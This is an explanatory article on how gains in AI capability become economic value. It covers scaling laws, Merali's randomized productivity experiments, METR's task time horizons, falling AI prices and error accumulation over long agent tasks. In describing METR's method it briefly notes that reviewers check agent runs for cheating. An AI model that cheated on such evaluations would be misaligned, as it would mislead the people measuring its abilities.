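# How AI capability gains turn into economic value, and how long human-level AI would take to transform the economy

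## The question and the terms it needs

Developers make artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable by training them with more computing power and by finding better methods. How far those gains raise what an economy produces is a separate question with two parts. The first is how much an improvement in a model is worth once people use it. The second is how many years would pass before the economy grew several times faster than it does today, if AI came to match people at most cognitive work.

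AI agents are systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. As of late 2026, they can finish software tasks that take a skilled person days. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could solve, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 programming tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Agents had also written imperfect but working versions of large programs, such as a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months.

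Output per hour in American businesses rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), slightly above the average of 2.2% a year since 1947. In the third quarter alone, it rose at an annual rate of 4.9%. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds productivity notably above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, though AI adoption explains little of the shift.

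Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a commentary from August 2026, opens with two quotations that mark the extremes. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote of standing "in the foothills of the singularity". The singularity is the point at which technical progress begins to feed on itself. If the statistics and the technologists are both right, there is a lag between gains in AI capability and gains in economic output, and the dispute is about how long it lasts.

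### Compute, models and agents

A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text. The training program compares each prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes.

A scaling law is a measured regularity that links training compute, or another input, to an outcome. The best-known ones have prediction error as the outcome and take roughly this form:

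L = E + A / C^α

Here L is the model's average error on text it has not seen, C is training compute, and E is the error that no model could remove, since text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit the constants A and α to the results of many training runs. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute leaves 89% of the removable error in place, and halving that error takes about a million times the compute. Companies have been willing to invest based on this law because it is regular, but the returns diminish steeply. The law also doesn't predict economic value. Customers don't pay for lower prediction error itself, and a small drop in it may bring a useful new skill or nothing they would notice.

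An agent is an AI model combined with software that gives it tools and manages the loop of action and response. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls this software a scaffold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the usual measure of how much an agent can take on. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which the agent would probably succeed half the time. The hours measure a task's difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a two-hour task. It may also fail at many two-hour tasks of other kinds.

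### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period, and real GDP is GDP adjusted for changes in prices. GDP leaves out anything without a price. If a patient uses a free chatbot instead of paying for a consultation, the patient may be better off while GDP falls. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that GDP may miss part of what people gain from AI for reasons like this.

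Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Its growth is roughly the growth of output minus the growth of hours. In the American figures above, output rose 2.6% and hours rose 0.2%, so productivity rose 2.4%.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, where capital means the buildings, machines and software that people work with. To calculate TFP growth, economists multiply the growth of hours worked and of capital by each one's share of national income, then subtract both results from output growth. If capital grew 3% in that same year and the weights were 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for capital (all three numbers are illustrative), labour would account for 0.1 points of the 2.6% and capital for 1.2, leaving TFP growth of about 1.3%. The other 1.1 points of labour productivity growth would come from giving each worker more capital. A boom in data centres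 can raise labour productivity in this way without raising TFP, the usual measure of technical progress.

### Where the interval begins

The interval starts with human-level AI, which usually means AI that at least matches a typical person across cognitive work. Definitions vary in how much they require. Karnofsky's (2016) *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines several related terms. High-level machine intelligence can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Artificial general intelligence could perform any intellectual task that a human can. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Economists tend to mean something near the middle of this range. For example,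 the *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, which opens a volume of conference papers, discusses systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across virtually all domains.

AI ability is so uneven that years could separate human-level performance in "most professions" from human-level performance on "any task". METR expects time horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so the same model might manage a day's programming and fail at some other job that takes a person minutes. Under a loose definition, human-level AI arrives when AI overtakes people at most of their work, but under a strict one it arrives only when AI's weakest skill has caught up, and by then its stronger skills may have been in economic use for a long time. The same course of events therefore gives a shorter interval between human-level AI and economic transformation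 when the definition is stricter.

Current models do not meet every version, so they do not settle the matter. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six of them on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

### Where it ends

Karnofsky introduced transformative AI as a term for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

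- It can perform, unaided, every necessary function of human scientists in developing some other technology that then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons might be.

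Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other, and the choice between them makes a large difference to the length of the interval. The jobs-and-wages definition tests ability and cost, so a machine that could do most professions at the same cost as a human would meet it on the day it appeared. The interval would then be zero, whatever happened to GDP afterwards. Under the first definition, the AI has to bring about a historic transition, which people could confirm only much later. The interval could also be negative. Karnofsky deliberately leaves open the case of AI that speeds up science enormously while lacking many human abilities, and such a system would be transformative before anyone had built human-level AI.

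Readers have often taken "transformative AI" to mean something smaller than Open Philanthropy intended. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* shows the intended scale with a chart of six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions. Muehlhauser also cautions that when Open Philanthropy gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, it did not necessarily expect the full impact to have arrived by then, only to have become more or less unavoidable. Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive and when it will transform economic output can therefore differ by many years without contradicting each other.

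*Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes using "transformative" for change on the scale of a single general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the internal combustion engine, and "radically transformative" for change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. They argue that irreversibility makes a change transformative, and that how transformative it is depends on how many areas of life it reaches, how basic those areas are, and how large and sudden the change is. Nuclear weapons fundamentally altered war between great powers almost at once, but they affected far fewer areas of life than electricity did.

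If AI's effects only have to match electricity's, the interval ends early, quite possibly before AI reaches human level. Matching the industrial revolution would require much more change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect the smaller transformation to come first, since steam power and the domestication of plants each preceded the revolution that grew out of them. The long-running debate about the interval concerns the larger transformation, and "transformative AI" without a qualifier is usually used in Karnofsky's sense.

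### Levels and growth rates

A threshold for economic growth would replace the historical comparison with a number statisticians can check. There is no agreed number, but forecasts suggest a range. Moll and Imas collect several from people close to the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15% a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas of "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as 100% a year. The two economists think 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

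They advise anyone who finds such rates hard to judge to begin with levels. Decide how many times richer the economy will be after some number of years, and only then work out the rate. If output multiplies by M in T years, the annual growth rate g is

g = M^(1/T) − 1

An economy that doubles in 15 years grows at 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as large in 15 years grows at 16.6%. The rest of this table uses the same calculation.

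| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,600 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 33,000 times | 1.1 billion times |

A rate of 4.7% is low compared with the forecasts but more than double the present American rate of about 2%. If growth stays at 2% for the first five of the 15 years, it has to average 6.1% over the remaining ten for output to double on time.

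The length of the interval depends heavily on the choice of threshold. If growth is 2% when human-level AI arrives and rises by one percentage point every year after that, it reaches 5% after three years, 10% after eight and 30% after 28. Two forecasters who agree on that path could report intervals that differ by 25 years if one uses a 5% threshold and the other uses 30%.

Defining transformation by a level of output also requires a deadline. At 2.3% growth a year, hardly more than today's rate, an economy becomes ten times as large in a century without any transformation. A higher growth rate has to last to count as transformation. A technology that raises output by a total of 15% over a decade adds about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes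 innovations by how long they raise productivity growth. Many do so only while adoption spreads, and stop once the market is saturated. The effect lasts longer for general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and prompt further inventions, and for inventions that change how people invent.

### The links of the chain

Between a larger training run and a faster-growing economy lie six links, and delay can enter at each of them.

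1. **Compute.** Developers need chips, buildings and electricity before they can train a larger model, and the training itself takes time.
2. **Time saved on tasks.** A better model has economic value when a person who uses it finishes a task sooner or does it better. People first have to find out which tasks those are, and checking the model's work eats into the saving.
3. **Long jobs.** Agents have to carry whole jobs through. METR points out that its test tasks are self-contained and that a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and looser standards of success. Its agents did worse on messier tasks.
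4. **Firms.** Diffusion is the spread of a technology in actual use, and it usually waits on complementary investment: the retraining, redesign and new equipment without which the technology does not pay. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found adoption widespread but shallow, with measured gains behind the gains that the executives perceived.
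5. **National output.** Some tasks resist AI, and when others depend on them they become bottleneck tasks. If AI does half of a ten-hour job in an instant, the job still takes five hours. How tightly such tasks bind depends on the elasticity of substitution, which expresses how easily more of one task or input makes up for less of another. Below one, the scarce input holds back the whole.
6. **Faster growth.** For growth to stay high, AI has to speed up the sources of growth themselves, by automating research or by letting machines build more machines. Moll and Imas count the automation of research among five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth, along with fast automation across the whole economy and enough buyers for what it produces.

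These delays can overlap. A firm that reorganises its work around today's agents completes part of the change before human-level AI exists, which shortens the interval by that much. A delay at one link can also cancel the gains at all the earlier ones. For example, a hospital's software may write reports in seconds while patients still queue for the same scanner.

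## From training compute to faster work: the experiments

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, has looked for scaling laws that predict how long professionals take to complete a task, a more useful outcome than prediction error. Merali has run two experiments on this and preregistered both, filing the plans publicly in advance. In each, Merali randomly assigned workers to one of 13 language models or to no AI. Because of this, the workers with better models should be no more able than the rest, and any differences in speed too large to be chance must come from the models.

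### Translators, then consultants, analysts and managers

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited 300 professional translators, who completed 1,800 short translation tasks from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translator did one task without help, to measure their skill, and then five more. They received $10 for all six tasks, plus $2 for each translation that expert graders scored at least 6 out of 7, so rushing could cost them money.

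A task took ten minutes on average without AI and just under seven with it. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute cut task time by 12.3%, raised the grade by 0.25 points and raised earnings per minute, including bonuses, by 16.1%. The slower half of translators, judged by their time on the first task, saved 21.1% of their time with each tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for the faster half.

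Translation is among the occupations most exposed to language models, so the result might not carry over to other work. A second experiment, which Merali (2025) published under the same main title, included over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. The models ranged from Llama 2 (released in 2023) to GPT-5 (2025). The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included evaluating suppliers' contracts and correcting a junior analyst's report on whether to open a textile plant in Greece. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable submission, or $30 if it was graded at least 5 out of 7.

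Each year of model progress, measured by release date, cut task time by 8%. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about 6%, half the reduction found for translators. The compute estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Merali also compares workers who had any of the 13 models with workers who had none, and reports that AI raised earnings per minute by 81% before bonuses. Merali's national estimate starts from this figure, which is a gain of 56 cents divided by a base of 69 cents. But the base is the constant in a regression that controls for profession and task, and such a constant normally describes one reference category of worker and task. The workers without AI averaged 98 cents a minute, and the gain from AI was 50% when calculated from plain averages.

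Average task time fell much less, from 1,600 seconds to about 1,500, a 6% drop that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two results are compatible because an average of earnings per minute gives great weight to the fastest workers. Suppose two people each take 20 minutes over a $15 task, and that with AI one takes 4 minutes and the other 36. Their total time is still 40 minutes, but their average earnings per minute have risen from 75 cents to $2.08. An employer with a fixed amount of work would care about total time, and by that measure the gain from AI in this experiment was small.

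### Separating compute from better algorithms

Newer models tend to have both more training compute and better algorithms, so the 8% a year combines the two. Merali separates them by subtraction, using the logarithm of task time so that percentage changes add up:

1. Log task time falls by 0.0069 for each month of release date, or 0.083 a year.
2. It falls by 0.0608 for each tenfold increase in training compute.
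3. Training compute grew about 6.1-fold a year over the period. On a logarithmic scale that is 0.785 of a tenfold increase, so compute accounts for 0.0608 × 0.785 = 0.048 a year.
4. The remaining 0.035 counts as algorithmic progress, which covers better architectures and training methods and anything else that improved over time.

Merali puts the split at 56% for compute and 44% for algorithms, though the rounded figures above give 58% and 42%.

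The split is much less certain than the exact percentages suggest. The standard error on the compute estimate is 0.0593, almost as large as the estimate, so the 95% confidence interval runs from more compute making people slower to compute explaining more than the whole gain. The two regressions also cover different people. The release-date regression includes workers without AI, whom Merali enters as if they had a model from November 2022, while the compute regression includes only AI users. Part of the yearly gain may therefore come from having AI at all, and subtracting compute's share from the total counts that part as algorithmic progress. An error in the opposite direction is also likely, because the compute regression does not hold release date fixed, so its estimate for compute includes some of the effect of better algorithms that arrived at the same time.

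### Why tool use held back the gains

Merali classes a task as agentic if it requires several steps with outside tools, such as building a project timetable in a spreadsheet and emailing it, or extracting data from several PDFs of more than 100 pages and running statistical tests on them. AI raised total earnings by 34 cents a minute on agentic tasks, compared with $1.58 a minute on the others.

The set-up explains much of this gap. Participants used a text chat window with little access to tools. A model could explain how to make the timetable, but the worker still had to open the spreadsheet and fill in the cells, and a better model did not make that quicker. Agents of late 2026 can work in the spreadsheet themselves, so the 34 cents probably understates what they would add.

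Merali also reports slower improvement on agentic tasks, where each year of model progress cut completion time by 4.8%, compared with 10.7% on non-agentic tasks. The gap mostly disappears when the regressions control for the workers' backgrounds and their experience with AI. The yearly figures are then 9.6% for agentic tasks and 10.5% for the others.

### From task time to national productivity

Merali then estimates what these gains would mean for the American economy over ten years. The method, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average gain on that work.

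1. AI can help with 19.9% of tasks, an estimate from 2023 that Acemoglu also used.
2. Labour makes up 57% of the cost of those tasks, so the affected labour is 0.199 × 0.57 = 11.3% of all costs.
3. Workers with AI start out 1.813 times as productive as workers without it. This is the 81% gain in earnings per minute.
4. Task time falls by a further 8% a year. After five years a task takes 0.92^5 = 66% as long, and productivity is 1.813 / 0.66 = 2.75 times the level without AI, a gain of 175%. Merali uses this midpoint as the average for the decade.
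5. The national gain is 0.199 × 0.57 × 1.75, or about 20%.

A 20% productivity gain over ten years is about 1.8% a year. That would nearly double recent US productivity growth, but it is far below the growth rates people mean by transformative AI. Merali's 2024 paper used the same multiplication with a gain of 61% per task and got 6.9%. The estimate rose from 6.9% to 20% entirely because the estimated gain per task was higher.

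The table repeats the calculation with one input changed at a time.

| Change | Gain on affected tasks | National gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 175% | 20% |
| Models stop improving | 81% | 9% |
| Start from the plain 50% gain in earnings per minute | 128% | 14% |
| Start from the 6% fall in average task time | 62% | 7% |
| Use the gain after ten years instead of five | 317% | 36% |
| AI affects twice as many tasks | 175% | 40% |

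The multiplication is a poor approximation here, because it works only for small changes and 175% is a large one. If AI did all the affected labour for nothing, it would free 11.3% of the economy's resources. An economy that kept producing everything in the same proportions could then produce 12.8% more (1 / 0.887 = 1.128), which is less than Merali's 20%. With a gain of 175% per task instead of free labour, output would rise by about 8%, or by about 12% if people kept spending the same share of their income on each kind of work as it became cheaper. Output would rise by 20% only if people responded to the lower prices by spending a larger share of their income on the work that AI speeds up. Merali's calculation excludes that response, because it assumes that the task structure of the economy stays fixed.

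**The steady trend.** Merali measured the 8% on models released over about two years and extended it for another five to reach the midpoint. For compute to keep contributing its share, the largest training runs would have to grow 6.1-fold a year, or about 8,400-fold over the five years. The trend is also based on only 13 models, but the regressions count every submission as separate evidence, which probably makes the trend look more certain than it is.

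The estimate that AI affects 19.9% of work dates from 2023, before agents could do much, and is probably too low for the decade ahead. A larger share would raise the national gain in proportion, as the last row of the table shows. But much of the added work would involve using tools, and Merali found small gains on that kind of work.

**A person on every task.** For the tasks that needed no tools, Merali also had experts grade what the models wrote on their own. These grades rose by 0.51 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged above 6 out of 7. People without AI averaged 3.52. People with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, so those with the strongest models handed in worse work than the models produced unaided, and many of them lost a $15 bonus as a result. Merali's experiment could not show why. The translators' grades, by contrast, did rise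 with better models, perhaps because professional translators can recognise a better translation when they read it. The 20% measures only speed, so the lost quality does not lower it, but it rests on the assumption that a person keeps working on every task alongside the AI.

The newest model in the experiment was GPT-5, used through a chat window. By late 2026, people were handing whole jobs to agents, so a yearly trend from the chatbot period may be a poor guide to the effects of agents.

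### Two recent models on one task

Experiments with newer models have become harder to run because few people now want to work without AI. In a February update on its studies of software developers, METR (2026) reported that the developers who expected the most from AI increasingly declined to take part, so the results probably missed the most active AI users. Lower pay also discouraged participation, as METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50.

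A study can avoid this by giving everyone AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did so in November. It randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

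At 8% a year, a saving of that size would take about seven years of model progress, but these two models came out less than a year apart. The comparison is loose, though, because METR tested only one task. That task suits agents well, since a computer can time each new version of the script and the agent can try many. The measure can also turn a small difference in results into a large difference in hours. If participants with Opus 4.6 made little progress in the last few hours, a slightly better model would save them those hours.

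A speed-up on one kind of task also speeds up the whole job by less. In a July note on AI researchers, METR (2026) calculated how much faster coding raises a researcher's total output, depending on how much of the job is coding and how well extra code can substitute for other work. If coding takes half the time and extra code cannot substitute for any of the other work, making coding 1.8 times as fast makes total output only 1.3 times as large.

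Time saved may also go into work of little value. In a survey of technical workers published in May (METR 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the change in the value of their work were between 1.4-fold and twofold. These are workers' own estimates and may well be too high. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer without it, but that the project did not particularly need. The time savings Merali found may likewise not bring equal gains in value in ordinary work, because Merali chose the tasks and participants could not spend the time they saved on something less useful.

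### The falling price of a given capability

AI progress can create value even when the best models get no better, because existing capabilities become cheaper. Merali's experiments could not measure this effect because participants paid nothing for their models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates how fast prices fall. It compares the lowest price of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, which leaves 0.53^4 = 8% of the original price after a year, a fall of about 13-fold.

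In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They fell fastest for new capabilities, by 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), compares these declines with the price histories of electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing, none of which ever fell in price as fast.

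Falling costs make AI worth using for jobs where it was previously too expensive. If an agent needs $130 of computing to do a job worth $50, nobody would use it. If that cost falls 13-fold over the next year, to $10, the agent becomes worth using even though it is no more capable. Falling costs most benefit long agent runs and methods that make many attempts and keep the best.

The benefit is much smaller where human time is the main expense. If an answer costs $1 and a person spends $10 worth of time checking it, cutting the answer's price 13-fold lowers the total cost from $11 to $10.08, or by 8%. Merali already treats the cost of running AI as negligible next to professional wages, so falling prices could add nothing to the 20%.

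Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. In a comment on their article, Nils Lehr adds that investors have covered large losses at AI companies. Part of the fall in price may therefore come from a subsidy to users that could end.

### Smooth gains or a jump

If AI became reliable enough that nobody had to check that $1 answer, the cost would drop at once from $11 to $1, and further cuts in the price of AI would then apply to the whole cost. A large part of the dispute over how quickly better models will pay off is therefore about whether AI's value grows smoothly with capability or jumps when a person is no longer needed.

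Merali's trend is the main experimental evidence for smooth growth. Task times fell fairly steadily with newer models, with no clear break at any one release. But this is weak evidence against a jump, because the experiment timed only people. Even if GPT-5 could do some of the tasks alone, the timings would still include the time a person took to read, edit and submit its answer. The grades suggest it sometimes could, since the strongest models scored above 6 on their own, while people using AI averaged 4.35.

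However, whether an employer can remove the person checking the AI's work depends on how often the AI fails and how much a failure costs, not just on its average grades. Suppose a check costs $10 and catches every error, and an error that slips through costs $200. The check is worth paying for as long as the AI fails more than 5% of the time. Improving reliability from 80% to 90% would not remove the need for the check, but improving it from 94% to 96% would. If an error costs $10,000, the AI has to fail less than once in a thousand tasks before the check can be dropped. A 50% time horizon gives little idea of when an agent will be that reliable.

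Each task may therefore show a jump while the total grows smoothly, because errors do more harm in some tasks than in others and the jumps come at different times. Many jumps could still happen at once if the same missing ability had held back all of those tasks. For example, the agentic tasks in Merali's experiment were all hindered by the chat window's lack of tools, and an agent that can use ordinary office software removes that obstacle from all of them at once.

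Even then, the saving may be slow to appear in a firm's wage bill. If AI can do nine of an employee's ten tasks without help, the firm still needs someone to do the tenth. The firm saves the whole salary only if AI takes over that task too, or if the firm can combine the leftover tasks of several employees into one job.

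## How long a job an agent can finish

If a firm could hand a whole project to an agent, it would have far fewer leftover tasks to reassign. This is one reason to expect much of AI's value to come from agents that work for days. An AI that only gives short answers leaves a person to plan the project, write each request, check each answer and join the pieces. Suppose a 40-hour project splits into 80 half-hour pieces, and each piece takes a person ten minutes of this work. The project then takes over 13 hours of human time, however fast the AI answers. If an agent does the whole project, and the person spends two hours describing it and two hours inspecting the result, it takes four hours of human time. Handing over the whole project also requires less skill. Someone who can't program may well be able to tell whether a finished program works, even though they couldn't have divided it into parts.

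Until recently, agents could rarely finish such projects. METR's 2025 announcement of the time horizon, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, noted that agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's. They often seemed to have the skills for each step but to struggle with stringing many steps together.

### How METR measures a time horizon

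METR estimates a model's time horizon in five steps:

1. It collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses estimates instead.
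3. The agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller β makes the gap wider.

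An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help only with the tasks in the last group.

The human times also come from people who are new to the task. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and expects someone who already knew the project to be faster. A 40-hour task might therefore take an experienced employee much less than a week. METR also doesn't count work that splits easily into independent pieces as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, even though a team of agents could do them all.

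### The trend up to November 2026

METR published the first estimate in March 2025. Its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth to better reasoning, better tool use, and greater reliability and self-awareness in carrying out tasks.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days with the old tasks to 131 with the new ones, and for models since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89. The choice of tasks also affected the estimates for individual models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one version of GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes,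 although neither model had changed.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on November 20 and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Progress has been faster than many specialists expected at the start of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, who works at METR, recalls forecasting in January that models would be able to finish 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that they would manage tasks longer than about 40 hours.

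The table shows how long each doubling time would take to turn a 40-hour horizon into one of 2,000 hours, about a working year.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 40 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.0 years |
| Models since 2023 (*Time Horizon 1.1*) | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 2.0 years |
| Models since 2024 (*Time Horizon 1.1*) | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.4 years |
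| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1.7 years |

The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a likely source of such an error that ErnestScribbler could not test for.

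A doubling in task length may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a human needs adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this range between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 60 minutes. This probably accounts for part of the rapid growth since 2024, and the same effect cannot happen again at the task lengths that matter now.

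Growth in the time horizon may also speed up. An AI that could do everything people can do would have an unlimited time horizon. Growth with a fixed doubling time would never reach that point, so growth must accelerate at some stage if such an AI is ever built. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) calls this a good argument but says there is little data on how sharply growth would accelerate. At least one well-known forecasting model is highly sensitive to the acceleration assumed.

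### Small errors over many steps

Reliability limits the length of a job because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the job, it completes n steps with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to work out the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

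At 99% success per step, the agent has a 50% chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing one of about 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the job it can finish at those odds ten times as long, because it removes nine errors in ten. If each step would take a person five minutes, a 40-hour project has 480 steps, and the agent needs 99.86% success per step for a 50% chance of finishing it.

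Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short questions can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't. A model whose accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point on such a test, but it can finish far longer jobs. Since employers often pay people for their time, the length of job an agent can finish may be a better guide to its economic value than its score on short questions.

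By this formula, the number of steps an agent can finish grows only as fast as its errors per step fall, so more training compute may not lengthen jobs much. In the earlier scaling-law example, ten times the compute left 89% of the removable prediction error in place. If errors per step fell that slowly too, ten times the compute would lengthen jobs by only 12%. For horizons to grow tenfold a year, as in METR's November update, fatal errors per step must fall about tenfold each year, either because agents make fewer mistakes or because they correct more of them. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten does as well as one that makes a mistake on 0.1% and repairs none.

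To test how well models sustain a long task, Sinha and colleagues designed one that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best Qwen3 and Gemma3 models fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task was no harder for the small models to understand.

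Accuracy also fell as the task went on, partly because the models were reading their own earlier mistakes. The researchers showed this by replacing the models' past answers with invented ones and varying how many were wrong. The more wrong answers they included, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before they answer did not. The reasoning models also completed far more steps in a single turn, with GPT-5 managing over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Keeping a running total is a very simple job that a short program can do without error, so the experiment is better evidence of why agents lose track than of how long a useful job they can do.

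### From even odds to reliable work

A customer who pays for a finished project will usually want much better than even odds. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert one success rate into another. Ord's hypothesis is that an agent has a constant failure rate: for each further hour that a task would take a person, the agent runs the same risk of failing. Its chance of success then halves with every additional 50% horizon, much as a radioactive substance decays:

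P = 0.5^(t / h)

If a long task were a chain of smaller ones, all necessary and about equally risky, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would be 1.4% of it. A 50% horizon of 40 hours would then mean an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, measured 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate implies about three times. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports METR's original figures as 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Ord's formula gives 44 minutes at 80%. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a 14-fold gap, though estimates for such long tasks are very uncertain.

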